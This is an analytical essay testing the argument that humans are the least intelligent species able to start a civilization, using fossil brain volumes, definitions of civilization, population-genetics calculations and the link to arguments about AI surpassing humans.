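# Are humans the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization?

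## The claim and where it comes from

Humans are the only species on Earth to have started a technological civilization, with farms, cities, writing and eventually industry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that might come to exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that humanity is probably better described as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Bostrom was the founding director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. His view is nearly the reverse of the natural conclusion that human intelligence lies near the upper end of what evolution can produce.

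Bostrom claims that human intelligence is about the least needed to build a civilization, so a noticeably less intelligent species would never have started one. He also treats building civilizations as a niche, an ecologist's word for a way of living that a species can take up, and holds that humans filled it "because we got there first", without being especially well adapted to it.

If humans had no competitors in building the first civilization, we can infer from their success only that they were good enough to do it. Similarly, the first vertebrates to move onto land were almost certainly bad at walking, but there were no better walkers to displace them. We could infer more about humans' ability if they had beaten several other species to civilization.

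Taken literally, "stupidest possible" is too strong, because it would be false if people with very slightly less ability could have planted wheat and founded towns. Bostrom hedges with "probably", and he offers the phrase as a better description of humans than the smartest species biology allows. A more testable version, the minimum claim, is that humans are at or just above the lowest intelligence at which a species can start a civilization.

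### The minimum claim and the headroom claim

Most people who defend the minimum claim do so to support a further one, the headroom claim, which says that intelligence far above the human level is possible. Bostrom's sentence contains part of the headroom claim, because he begins by denying that humans are the smartest possible biological species. The minimum claim is largely about the past, so fossils, archaeology and genetics bear on it. The headroom claim is about what brains or machines could be, which fossils and archaeology can't settle.

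Either claim could be true without the other. Five years before the book, Bostrom (2009) argued for headroom without appealing to the minimum, in a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*. The online magazine Edge had asked a group of scientists and writers what would change everything, and Bostrom answered that greater intelligence would. He argued that human brain power is probably the main limit on how fast civilization develops, but that, unlike the speed of light, it is not fixed. Brains can be enhanced, and machines can in principle process information at least as efficiently as nervous systems. This argument would hold even if half of present human ability had been enough to invent farming.

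It is odder but still coherent to hold that humans are both the least intelligent species that could have built a civilization and about as intelligent as anything can be. Philosophy Now's *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* draws on the biologist John Maynard Smith, who counted human language among the major transitions in the history of life, alongside sexual reproduction and many-celled bodies. According to the essay, Maynard Smith concluded that human-level intelligence could not lie on a continuous scale with the cleverness of other primates and had to come from a discontinuity in evolution. If that is right, and no further step of the kind exists, the first species to take the step would be at the minimum for civilization and also near the upper limit of intelligence. Showing that greater intelligence is possible therefore requires more than showing that humans are at the minimum.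 It also requires the premise that the relevant ability comes in degrees that continue above the human level.

### Before and after *Superintelligence*

By 2010, before Bostrom's remark, people discussing the future of artificial intelligence online were describing humans as only just on the cusp of general intelligence, meaning the ability to reason about almost any subject. They were already arguing that, in evolutionary terms, hardly any time has passed since the brightest of our ancestors first became able to transform the world, so we should expect to be roughly as dull as a world-transforming species can be. By 2011, a version that differed from Bostrom's later phrase by only a few words was circulating.

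Critics objected just as early that no one could know this from a sample of one. Defenders replied that the sample is larger, because *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and several other hominins (species on the human branch since it split from the chimpanzee branch) never built a civilization. This partly answers the objection, but those species were close relatives of ours, so they are not independent trials. They also might have been able to build a civilization under different conditions.

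*How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012), a post on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, examines a version of the minimum claim that it credits to the writer Gwern. Gwern uses the claim to explain why civilized life keeps presenting people with problems they find hard. If our species could solve such problems easily, it could probably have built a civilization earlier, when it was less intelligent, and it would then have faced the same problems with less ability to solve them. The post compares this idea with the archaeology of the first cities and largely rejects it. It attributes the timing of civilization mainly to climate, diet and the supply of storable grain. Its author sees no reason to think that civilization would have come much sooner even if people 100,000 years ago had carried every gene relevant to intelligence that people carry today. If so, the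 date of the first cities is poor evidence of how much intelligence they required.

The best-known version of the idea is a sentence of Bostrom's from 2014. An online collection of quotations cites it to Bostrom (2014), *Science AMA series*, a question session he held on Reddit that September, but also gives a page number, 53, which fits a book rather than a web thread.

*How intelligent are we?*, a 2018 post on the blog Technically Exists, gives a fuller statement. It first argues for the minimum claim on the grounds that chimpanzee-like brains took about five million years to become human ones, and that the time since the first farms has been far too short for evolution to add much. It then infers that there is headroom above human intelligence, because the lowest intelligence sufficient for civilization is unlikely to also be the highest that physics permits. The essay usefully separates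 the two claims, and the step from the first to the second is a judgement of likelihood that someone who accepted Maynard Smith's discontinuity could reject.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come close to the minimum claim without making it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that artificial superintelligence would kill everyone. An online supplement to the book, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, uses the difference between humans and chimpanzees as evidence of a threshold effect, in which a small change in some quantity produces a large change in results. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts. Human brains are three or four times larger, with some differences in wiring and a more developed prefrontal cortex, and they evolved in small steps. Yet only humans have been to the moon. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with nuclear fission,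 where a chain reaction in uranium dies out if each neutron released leads on average to slightly less than one further neutron, but keeps growing if the average is slightly more than one.

In the fission comparison, a reaction runs away whether each neutron produces 1.01 new neutrons or 1.5, so someone who knows only that it ran away can conclude only that the figure is above one. Similarly, the gap between humans and chimpanzees suggests that a threshold lies somewhere between them, but it does not show that humans are just past it, as the minimum claim requires. Defenders of the claim need the evidence of timing to show that.

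### Why the claim matters to those who make it

The minimum claim is mainly used to argue that machines could surpass people by a wide margin. If humans are near the bottom of the range of civilization-builders, AI has no natural stopping place at human level. Bostrom follows Yudkowsky in suggesting that the distance between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the distance between Einstein and a superintelligence, and the minimum claim makes that easier to accept. Technically Exists adds that brain-machine interfaces and genetic engineering would also matter more if intelligence can rise far above the human level. The first chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book discusses whether intelligence has a practical ceiling, as the online *Resources for Chapter 1* note, but their warning does not depend on thresholds, only on AI systems continuing to improve until they pass us.

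Even if the minimum claim is true, it doesn't establish when such machines might arrive or what they would be like. In the Reddit session, Bostrom called himself fairly agnostic about when superintelligence might arrive. One questioner imagined a bear writing a book about superbears and assuming they would have bigger claws, then asked why human ideas about superintelligence should be any better. Bostrom granted that those ideas are quite possibly, even probably, very naive.

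### The timeline

The same few dates and brain sizes recur in arguments about the minimum claim. The figures below are rounded. The brain volumes are typical values, and individuals varied widely.

| Stage | Approximate date | Typical brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee branch | 7 to 6 million years ago | about 400 cm³ in chimpanzees today |
| *Australopithecus*, small-brained hominins that walked upright | 4 to 2 million years ago | 400 to 550 cm³ |
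| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 100,000 years ago | from about 600 cm³ in early fossils to 1,100 cm³ or more in late ones |
| Neanderthals | 400,000 to 40,000 years ago | 1,400 to 1,500 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | from about 300,000 years ago | about 1,350 cm³ today |
| Farming | from about 12,000 years ago | (same species) |
| Cities and writing | from 6,000 to 5,000 years ago | (same species) |
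| Industry | from about 250 years ago | (same species) |

The oldest dates are the least certain. Brewminate's *Journey to Sapiens* puts the split from the chimpanzee branch at about seven million years ago, while Technically Exists uses five million. The argument does not depend on which is right. The dates for farming and cities are more certain, though both developed gradually. The 2012 LessWrong post traces grain storage in the Near East from crude stone-lined pits around 9500 BCE to raised buildings by 6000 BCE that could keep 80 tons of wheat in good condition for four years or more. Ur, in what is now southern Iraq, was a trading village around 4000 BCE and had a built-up core of 37 acres a thousand years later.

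Brains grew slowly by comparison. The biologist E. O. Wilson, cited in Scientific American's *An Unlikely Ascendancy*, estimated that brain volume rose by about a tablespoonful (15 cm³) every 100,000 years between two million and 250,000 years ago, which implies a total gain of some 260 cm³. The fossil volumes in the table suggest a rather larger gain, so Wilson's rate is only a rough guide. But even at three times that rate, brains would have grown by only about 5 cm³ in the 12,000 years since the first farms, less than half of one per cent of a modern brain. This slow growth is the basis for the idea that our species built civilization at whatever level of intelligence it had just reached.

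The calculation covers only brain volume, which is an imperfect guide to ability. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours but built no cities. Selection can also change how a brain works without changing its size, so a constant volume since the first farms would not prove that ability stayed constant.

A harder problem for the minimum claim is the gap between the first *Homo sapiens* and the first farms. Civilization began about 288,000 years after our species appeared, a wait some twenty-four times as long as all the time since. That gap is short compared with the seven million years since the split from chimpanzees, but it included an earlier warm period, from roughly 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, when civilization did not begin. Whether civilization began soon after our ancestors became capable of it depends on when they became capable, and we cannot determine that date from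 brain volumes alone.

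## What "least intelligent", "capable" and "civilization" mean

The minimum claim could be true or false depending on what "least intelligent", "capable" and "civilization" mean. "Civilization" is the easiest to examine, because each of its meanings gives a date for when civilization began.

### Civilization

Cities, writing and industry all depended on farming, which came first, but farming is too easy a test of intelligence. Leafcutter ants grow fungus for food, and people don't generally consider them a civilization. Requiring cities with writing is stricter and closer to ordinary usage. Merriam-Webster defines one sense of "civilization" as the stage at which people attain writing and keep written records. But this test would exclude the Inca empire, which kept its accounts on knotted cords.

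Science-based industry is an even stricter standard. Astronomers who search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) need a test they can apply with a telescope, and *Seti with Ska*, a paper on using the Square Kilometre Array radio telescope, considers several. Problem solving would include even bacteria, and tool use would include crows, apes and Neanderthals. Ancient Egypt is a doubtful case, because Egyptians knew that a triangle with sides of 3, 4 and 5 has a right angle but left no evidence that they understood why. The paper chooses the emission of radio waves that astronomers can distinguish from natural ones.

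Humans have passed that test only recently. According to *Introducing the Exoplanet Escape Factor and the Fishbowl Worlds* (2024), we have spent 97.6 per cent of our history as a civilization without making electromagnetic emissions. The remaining 2.4 per cent would be 120 years if that history began 5,000 years ago, so the estimate seems to count from the first cities and writing. The paper also notes that a species on a planet that is hard to leave could still send radio signals. A test based on spaceflight would therefore partly measure how hard the planet is to leave.

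All these tests apply to societies, whereas the minimum claim is about a species. *Recommendations from the Ad Hoc Committee on SETI Nomenclature* (Wright, Sheikh and colleagues, 2018) defines intelligence, for the purposes of SETI, as the ability to deliberately engineer technology that astronomers might detect. A species can have this ability long before any of its societies uses it. The Romans, for example, built no radio transmitters but belonged to the species that later did. Wright and colleagues also advise care with the word "civilization", which they consider a poor synonym for "technological species". *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) uses "advanced technological civilization" for a community of intelligent beings that can manipulate matter and energy on a large enough scale, but says that no precise and useful definition is available.

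Bostrom's phrase "starting a technological civilization" is ambiguous. "Technological" suggests industry, but "starting" suggests the first farms and towns. Technically Exists uses both senses, since its claim is about a technological civilization but its dates start from the Agricultural Revolution. The choice makes little difference to how long civilization took to appear, because the time from the origin of our species to the first factories is only about 4 per cent longer than the time to the first farms. It matters more for what abilities the founders needed, because planting wheat and designing a steam engine are very different tasks.

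The most natural reading combines the two, so that a species starts a technological civilization when it begins farming and building towns in a way that can lead to industry without further biological evolution. When a critic asked how much civilization was enough, an early online defender of the claim similarly replied that what counts is the process of things taking off.

Starting a civilization also differs from keeping one going. A species might maintain techniques it could never have invented, or it might found towns and then fail to run anything as complicated as an electricity grid. Bostrom's claim is only about starting a civilization. People sometimes defend the minimum claim by saying that modern society would collapse if we were noticeably less intelligent, but even if that is true, it concerns maintenance.

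### Capable under what conditions?

A species might be intelligent enough for civilization and still never start one. The online essay *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* allows for this when it discusses the Great Filter, a supposed obstacle that stops almost all life from spreading among the stars. It lists the step from dolphin to human intelligence and the step from human intelligence to technological civilization as separate places where the obstacle might lie.

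Some conditions for the second step have nothing to do with minds. A steady climate helps farmers, for example, and potters and smiths need fire. *The Oxygen Bottleneck for Technospheres* (2023) argues that fire-based technology needs a high concentration of oxygen in the air, and that complex life can exist with less. However intelligent they were, the inhabitants of a planet with too little oxygen could not fire bricks or smelt metal by burning fuel. The paper allows that they might conceivably find another source of energy.

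"Capable" can therefore have a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, a species is capable of civilization if it would start one in some possible setting, such as a valley full of wild grain and docile animals, given a million years. Modest intelligence might be enough there. In the strong sense, a species is capable only if it would start a civilization in its actual setting, and even *Homo sapiens* of 100,000 years ago might not qualify. The threshold, meaning the lowest level of ability at which a species would start a civilization, has no definite value until someone specifies the conditions, including the species' body, its numbers and the time available.

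The first example is a dolphin-like species with human intelligence but no hands. In *Implications of Brain Evolution in Cetaceans and Primates*, the anthropologist Dean Falk (2022) asks why whales don't write articles like hers. A sperm whale's brain weighs over 7,700 grams on average, more than five times the weight of a human's. But cetaceans (whales, dolphins and porpoises) have no hands or fingers. They rarely use tools, apart from some dolphins that carry sponges, and they make nothing comparable to the nests that wild apes build in trees. Falk reasons that cetacean-like beings on a far older planet might have minds far beyond those of Earth's whales, but would still have no complex tools unless they had evolved limbs for handling things.

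The imaginary dolphins are as intelligent as we are, but they fail to build a civilization because they can't knap a stone or light a fire under water. A much more intelligent dolphin might find a way round this, for instance by training animals that have arms. If so, the intelligence threshold for a species with a dolphin's body would be very high, and if not, no level of intelligence would be enough. Either way, we can't infer from real dolphins' lack of a civilization how intelligent a species with hands would need to be to build one.

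Hands may not be essential. In *Children of time* (2023), the earth scientist Giovanni Mussini cites New Caledonian crows, which use their beaks to make hooked probes from twigs and leaves, as evidence that complex technology does not require primate-like limbs. Good limbs are not enough either. Octopuses have eight dexterous arms and can solve puzzles, but they die after mating, and one reader of *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* argued that this prevents them from passing a culture on to their young. Another replied that octopuses that never mated could raise the young instead. That would change how octopuses live without necessarily making them any cleverer.

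A statistical argument also suggests that habitat matters. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Technological Intelligence in Land and Oceans*, Lingam, Balbi and Mahajan (2023) cite evidence that worlds with oceans and no continents are common in our galaxy. If technological species arose as readily in oceans as on land, the odds that a given one arose on land might be only about 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. To explain why humans arose on land without treating us as an unlikely exception, they suggest that technological species emerge less often in oceans, that oceans stay suitable for a shorter time, or that few oceans are suitable at all. The argument assumes that the one technological species we know of is typical. It also leaves open whether life in the sea makes intelligence harder to evolve or harder to use.

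For social insects, it is hard to say whether the individual's intelligence counts or the colony's. In *Can Social Insects Have a Civilization?*, the writer Michael Chorost (2015) treats the colony as the thinking unit, because a single insect's brain is too small for serious thought. His first answer is no, because he argues that language and planning need long-term memory, which physically separate insects have nowhere to store. For example, an ant that finds food lays a scent trail on the way home, and other ants follow and reinforce it, but once the food is gone the scent evaporates and the information is lost.

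He then imagines how a colony could acquire it. Larvae in a honeycomb stay in one place, so if they could touch their neighbours through the wax and adjust the signals between them, they might form a network that worked like a brain. Chorost calls this a just-so story and claims only that it is possible. His initial "no" is also less secure than it looks, because humans are physically separate too, and their libraries hold far more than any person remembers. Ants, however, have no way to record or consult knowledge like this.

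Some definitions of civilization are also broad enough to include insect colonies. Termites build mounds that resemble cities, and Wright and colleagues accept that the tunnels under an anthill are a somewhat ambiguous case between natural and artificial. If large buildings and a division of labour were enough, a species would need almost no intelligence to build a civilization. But a termite mound's design changes only as fast as termites evolve, so a useful definition must include cumulative culture, meaning knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent.

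Finally, a species might have human hands and human intelligence but consist of only five hundred individuals on one small island, with no grain worth planting, no metal ore and no animal strong enough to pull a plough. They would very probably go on fishing and gathering for as long as they lasted, though the same individuals might have founded cities on a continent. The intelligence needed to build a civilization would therefore be higher on the island than on the continent.

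### The intelligence of a species

Calling a species the least intelligent of its kind requires a scale of intelligence, and anatomy does not provide one. Sperm whales have far larger brains than humans, and squirrel monkeys have larger brains relative to their body size, at 4 per cent of body mass against our 1.9 per cent. Of the 76 primate species that Falk compared, 30 had relatively larger brains than ours. *The Octopus, the Dolphin and Us* explicitly assumes something like a linear scale of intelligence, but acknowledges that an octopus might do well on one kind of ability and badly on another.

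The minimum claim is informative only if we can describe the relevant abilities (learning, planning, inventing, communicating) separately from what they led to. In *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, another page of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares use "human-level intelligence" for whatever quality lets humans build and maintain a technological civilization when chimpanzees can't. They point out that aliens with technology like ours might play better chess and do worse mathematics, or think faster with poorer memories. Their definition works for naming the difference between us and chimpanzees, but it would not work for the minimum claim, because any species that builds a civilization would have enough intelligence by definition.

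Even with a scale, a species does not have one level of intelligence, because its members differ. We could mean the intelligence of the average member, that of the most able few, or what a group can achieve by pooling knowledge and dividing work. A species can be high on one of these measures and low on another. Chorost's imaginary colony is capable as a group even though its individuals are very limited. A species of highly intelligent animals that lived alone would have almost no joint ability.

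Inherited potential also differs from the ability people develop. In many countries, average intelligence test scores rose during the twentieth century too quickly for genetic change to explain, and the usual explanations include better food and more schooling. Food may have mattered in prehistory too. According to the 2012 LessWrong post on the origins of cities, the human brain needs a particular fatty acid to develop, which early humans got from fish in African lakes and rivers. The post also suggests that the first farmers ate worse than the hunter-gatherers before them. If so, the people who began civilization may have developed less of their potential than their ancestors had.

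The minimum claim is about what evolution had produced, so it must concern inherited potential. But people build towns with the abilities they have developed, and civilization then raises those abilities through schools and books. We should therefore compare species by what they would achieve with the food and upbringing available before civilization. The test scores of people who have been to school are a poor guide to that.

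### Rare ability and large numbers

In 2011 a critic of the minimum claim argued that average intelligence matters less than the claim's defenders suppose. As far as he could tell, speech is the main thing that makes civilization possible, and people of well below average intelligence can speak. He added that most major advances seem to come from outliers, so a species as a whole need not be as intelligent as ours to build a civilization.

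But the number of outliers depends on the average. Suppose that ability follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the advances leading to civilization come only from people at least three standard deviations above the present human average. The standard deviation measures how widely people are spread around the average. On an IQ scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, these people would score at least 145. About 1,350 people in every million would score that high.

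If the average falls by one standard deviation and the spread stays the same, the same mark is four standard deviations above the new average. Only about 0.003 per cent of people exceed it, or 32 in every million. That share is about 43 times smaller than before, so a population would have to be about 43 times larger to contain as many of them.

| Fall in the average | Share above the old mark | Population needed for the same number |
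|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135% | same as before |
| Half a standard deviation | 0.023% | about 6 times larger |
| One standard deviation | 0.003% | about 43 times larger |
| Two standard deviations | 0.00003% | about 4,700 times larger |

This partly supports the critic. An island of five hundred people with our abilities would have, on average, fewer than one person above the mark at any time. A continent of five million people whose average was one standard deviation lower would have about 160. If starting a civilization depends on outliers, the less intelligent species is more likely to do it.

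More time can make up for fewer people above the mark in the same way. If advances come at a rate proportional to the number of such people, and nobody forgets them, a species with one forty-third as many needs 43 times as long to make the same progress. About 6,000 years passed between the first farms and the first cities. That would have become some 258,000 years, nearly the whole age of our species, and the steady climate in which farming began might not have lasted that long. After a fall of only half a standard deviation, it would have taken about 35,000 years.

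The factor of 43 depends heavily on the assumptions. It would be about 17 if the people needed were only two standard deviations above the human average, and about 110 if they were four above. If anyone of at least average human ability could contribute, the share of contributors would fall only from 50 per cent to 16, a factor of about three. If ability varied one third more widely in the less intelligent species than in ours, both species would have the same share of people above the original threshold. No one knows whether ability follows a normal curve so far from the average, or whether a single scale describes it.

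The calculation also leaves out everyone below the mark. An invention is little use unless ordinary people can learn it, teach it and repair it, and a fall in average intelligence might make them worse at all three. A larger population might not make up for that. A species might also be unable to become 43 times more numerous before it invents farming, because it may need farming to feed so many people.

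The minimum ability needed therefore depends on a species' numbers and how much time it has. A species somewhat less able than ours might still start a civilization if it were more numerous or had longer to do it, provided its ordinary members could preserve what the ablest discovered. The phrase "stupidest possible" has no clear meaning unless conditions such as population size and available time are specified.

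The most defensible version of the minimum claim concerns a species with human bodies, as numerous as humans were when farming began and living in the climate of the past 12,000 years. The claim is that such a species would probably not have started a civilization in that time if its inherited ability had been noticeably lower than ours. "Civilization" means farms and towns whose cumulative culture can lead to industry without further biological evolution. "Noticeably lower" means that the whole distribution of ability, including outliers, is about one standard deviation below the present human one. The long wait before farming supports this claim only if the wait ended because ability rose, not because the climate or population size changed.

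## The argument from timing, step by step

The timing argument compares the millions of years over which evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence with the roughly 12,000 years people took to get from the first farms to factories.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence rose gradually among the hominins.
2. A species can start a civilization only if its intelligence reaches some threshold.
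3. A species that crosses the threshold starts a civilization soon afterwards.
4. Evolution adds little intelligence between the crossing and the start.
5. Therefore the first species to start a civilization stands just above the threshold.

If intelligence did not rise gradually, a species might jump from well below the threshold for civilization to well above it. It would then far exceed the minimum even if it began farming immediately.

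Some threshold must exist, since bacteria will never build a civilization, but it may not be sharp. A species slightly less intelligent than humans might only have needed more time, as it would if progress depends on rare talent. In that case, the chance of starting a civilization rises gradually over a range of intelligence, and defenders of the argument can conclude at most that humans are low in that range.

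If a species crosses the threshold long before it builds a civilization, evolution has time to make it more intelligent. The minimum claim assumes the climate of the past 12,000 years, so hominins of the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago, were already above the threshold if they could have farmed in such a climate. Even if the Pleistocene climate made farming impossible, the time before it improved counts as part of the delay between crossing the threshold and building a civilization.

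The premise that evolution adds little during the wait fails if selection for intelligence was strong. But a long wait and fast evolution seriously weaken the argument only in combination. A species that waited 200,000 years could still be close to the threshold if its intelligence hardly changed, and so could one that evolved quickly but waited only a few centuries.

The premises also suggest why human intelligence is at its present level. Technically Exists argues that the growth from chimpanzee brains to human ones was fairly smooth and was unlikely to end on its own just as civilization began. On this view, intelligence stopped rising because it was high enough for people to start building a civilization, not because it had reached a natural limit.

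### Calculating the overshoot

The overshoot, meaning how far above the threshold a species stands when its civilization begins, has two parts:

overshoot = size of the crossing step + (rate of increase × delay)

The crossing step is the change that takes the species from just below the threshold to above it. If intelligence rises smoothly, this step is tiny. The rest of the overshoot is whatever intelligence evolution adds between that step and the start of civilization.

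Researchers can't measure the intelligence of extinct hominins, so they usually use brain volume instead, which they estimate from the inside of fossil skulls. A rise of about 900 cm³ in three million years gives an average rate of 0.3 cm³ per thousand years, twice Wilson's estimate. The figure of 900 cm³ is about right. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) gives an average of 446 cm³ for *Australopithecus afarensis*, which lived between about 3.9 and 3 million years ago, and 1,330 cm³ for living humans, a difference of 884 cm³. Its average for Pleistocene *Homo sapiens* is higher, at 1,499 cm³, which would make the rise about 1,050 cm³ and the rate 0.35 cm³ per thousand years. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives almost the same range.

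An average over three million years could still be too low for the recent past. In *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (2022), the palaeontologist Philip Gingerich combined fourteen earlier studies covering 233 skulls. He fitted a line that assumes brains grew by a constant percentage, so the growth in cubic centimetres speeds up as brains get larger, reaching about 0.59 cm³ per thousand years at the recent end. He also found that most of the growth happened in two phases, from 2 to 1.5 million years ago and from about 700,000 to 10,000 years ago. If all 900 cm³ had been added in those two phases, which together lasted about 1.2 million years, the rate within them would be 0.75 cm³ per thousand years, which is a reasonable upper figure for a long-term trend.

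The delay ends with the first farms, but to find how far people today are above the threshold, we have to count the years up to the present. That time is about 12,000 years if the first farmers had only just become capable of farming, and 300,000 years if our species was capable from the start. The figure of 60,000 years corresponds to a date in between.

| Time since crossing the threshold | Added at 0.3 cm³ per thousand years | Added at 0.75 cm³ per thousand years |
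|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years | about 4 cm³ | 9 cm³ |
| 60,000 years | 18 cm³ | 45 cm³ |
| 300,000 years | 90 cm³ | 225 cm³ |

Gingerich cites a set of 906 modern brains whose standard deviation is equivalent to about 124 cm³. An addition of 4 cm³ is 0.03 standard deviations, which no one would notice. The 18 cm³ added in 60,000 years is 0.15 standard deviations, which is still small. Over 300,000 years, the additions are 0.7 standard deviations at the lower rate and 1.8 at the higher one. The timing argument is therefore compatible with a delay of tens of thousands of years, but whether it is compatible with a delay of hundreds of thousands depends on which rate is right.

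### What brain volume leaves out

These figures are less precise than they look. Tattersall and his co-authors mention a skull from Ngawi in Java whose volume was 870 cm³ when researchers measured a cast by displacing water and 959 cm³ when they used a digital scan. The 89 cm³ difference is almost exactly what the lower rate adds in 300,000 years. Averages over many skulls are more reliable than one measurement, but several of the species are known from only a few skulls.

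The trend toward larger brains may also have reversed. Tattersall's averages imply that living humans have brains 169 cm³ smaller than Pleistocene members of the same species, while Gingerich finds only a slight reduction since the end of the Pleistocene. If brain volume were a good measure of intelligence, the people who built civilization would have been less intelligent than their recent ancestors, and the overshoot would have shrunk during part of the wait. Hardly anyone draws that conclusion, which suggests that small changes in brain volume are weak evidence of changes in intelligence.

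Ability can also change without a change in brain volume. Tattersall and colleagues point out that australopiths began to make stone tools without any growth in their brains, although toolmaking was very demanding by the standards of the time and today's great apes don't do it in the wild. *Australopithecus garhi*, which may have cut up carcasses with such tools, had a brain of about 450 cm³, the same size as its earlier relatives' brains.

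Brains might even have grown for reasons unrelated to the usefulness of intelligence. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (2024), the biologist Mauricio González-Forero presents a mathematical model of how brain and body develop and evolve. The model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species without direct selection for larger brains. In the model, brain size is genetically linked to the number of ovarian follicles that mature late in development, so brains grow as a by-product of selection on fertility. This shows that our ancestors' brains could have grown this way, but not that they did. If they did, the history of brain size is weaker evidence of how strongly selection favoured intelligence, and the rate in the overshoot formula might be the wrong rate for ability.

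Based on the table, if ability rose at anything like the long-term pace of brain volume, a delay of 12,000 or even 60,000 years would have added little to it. But ability may have risen faster or slower than that, and its pace may not have been steady.

### Was the rise gradual?

The formula's first term, the crossing step, is negligible only if there were no large jumps. Tattersall and his colleagues think there were, calling the growth of hominin brains extremely episodic and irregular. They argue that drawing it as a smooth curve hides the many separate species involved. They give average brain sizes of about 959 cm³ for *Homo erectus* and about 1,227 cm³ for *Homo heidelbergensis*, a later species. If the threshold lay at 1,000 cm³ and *Homo heidelbergensis* arose in a single short burst, its members would have averaged 227 cm³ above the threshold as soon as they crossed it. That is as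 much as 300,000 years of waiting would add at the higher rate.

The largest recent analysis supports the opposite view. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) used 285 measurements of brain volume to separate changes within each species over time from differences between species. Because researchers disagree about the fossils' ages, body weights and family relationships, the team repeated each analysis 1,000 times with different versions of the data and the family tree. After adjusting for body size, they found that brains grew over time within species, and that the number of branchings leading to a species did not predict its brain size. The growth was faster in later species. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* uses a different method and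 also finds that the growth accelerated.

Gingerich's work helps explain how careful researchers can disagree about the same skulls. When he grouped the fossils into periods of 100,000 years, he found long spells without change alternating with spells of steady growth. Shorter periods made the spells of growth indistinguishable from random drift, and longer periods did the same to the spells without change. A single line through all three million years makes the whole history look like steady growth. Whether the growth looks gradual therefore depends partly on the time scale, and the fossils are too few and too poorly dated to show what happened from one millennium to the next.

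Moderately uneven growth does not weaken the timing argument. Growth in two phases of half a million years or more is still slow compared with the history of farming. Only a large jump within a few generations would matter, and Püschel and colleagues found no sign that the appearance of new species brought such jumps. A population's average also fluctuates from one generation to the next, which sets a lower limit on the size of the crossing step. Gingerich infers changes of about 0.15 standard deviations, or 19 cm³, per generation. Some of that is probably measurement noise, because the figure falls to 0.009 when he groups the skulls. Even the full 19 cm³ is no more than the lower long-term growth rate adds in about 60,000 years.

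A jump in ability without a jump in brain volume is harder to rule out. Tattersall and colleagues hold that modern human thought began when people invented language, using brains that had evolved the capacity for it earlier. Language let people think with symbols, and they see its invention as a departure from the long trend in brain size rather than its high point. If they are right, behaviour changed suddenly, but the inherited ability that made language possible was older, which would lengthen the delay in the argument. A genetic change that suddenly made language possible would be a true jump across the threshold, and could immediately put the brain well above what farming requires.

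### Could evolution have added much during the wait?

Defenders of the argument often assume that a few thousand years is too short for evolution to matter. Two calculations show that whether this is true depends on the kind of evolution they mean.

The first concerns a new mutation. Suppose that a mutation appears in one individual and that its carriers leave, on average, 3 per cent more offspring than everyone else. Its fitness advantage, *s*, is then 0.03. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives the standard results from population genetics. The mutation has a probability of about 2*s*, here 6 per cent, of spreading to the whole population, since chance usually eliminates it while its carriers are still few. On average the same mutation would have to arise about 17 times before it caught on. If it does spread, it takes about

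2 ln(*N*) / *s* generations,

where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm. For 500,000 individuals, the logarithm is 13.1 and the answer is 875 generations. At 25 years to a generation, that is almost 22,000 years. Only about 480 generations have passed since the first farms, so even a mutation that arose among the first farmers would need an advantage of about 5.5 per cent to have reached everyone by now. The size of the population matters much less than the size of the advantage. With five million people instead of half a million, the first mutation would need 1,028 generations.

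The wait is longest when changes depend on one another. In Yudkowsky's example, gene B is useful only to individuals who have gene A, and gene C only to those who have both. Selection can't favour B much until A is common, or C until both are, so the three must spread more or less in turn. About 240,000 generations have passed since the split from the chimpanzee branch, enough for some 270 genes to spread one after another at 875 generations each. In 300,000 years 13 could spread this way, and in 12,000 years none could. Yudkowsky thinks this is why human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains and contain so few new parts, even though selection for intelligence was probably strong. If greater intelligence depended on long sequences of new mutations, the premise that evolution added little during the wait would be fairly safe.

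The second calculation starts from standing variation, the genetic differences a population already contains. People differ in height, for example, largely because each person carries a different mix of thousands of common variants, most with a tiny effect. Selection can raise the average of a trait by making the variants that increase it slightly more common. It can act on all of these variants at once, without waiting for a new mutation to appear or for any one variant to spread to everybody.

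Plant and animal breeders predict the result with a simple equation:

change in the average per generation = heritability × selection differential

Heritability is the share of the differences between individuals that is due to the additive effects of genes, and the selection differential is how far the parents' average is above the average of their whole generation. Suppose that heritability is 0.5 and that the parents, weighted by how many children they have, average 0.02 standard deviations above their generation. That is 0.3 IQ points, too little for anyone to notice. The next generation's average then rises by half of that, or 0.01 standard deviations. If this happens in every generation for 12,000 years, or 480 generations of 25 years, the total is 4.8 standard deviations, or 72 IQ points. With generations of 29 years, the total is still more than 4 standard deviations.

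Weak selection can produce such a large change because small shifts in many variants add up. Take a trait that depends on 1,000 variants with equal, independent effects, each of which makes up half the copies of its gene. If each variant goes from 50 to 51 per cent, the average rises by about 0.9 of the standard deviation that the genes produce. The change in any single gene is negligible, but all the changes raise the average, whereas within one individual the variants that raise the trait and those that lower it mostly cancel out. To produce the full 4.8 standard deviations with a heritability of 0.5, the variants would only have to go from 50 per cent to about 58.

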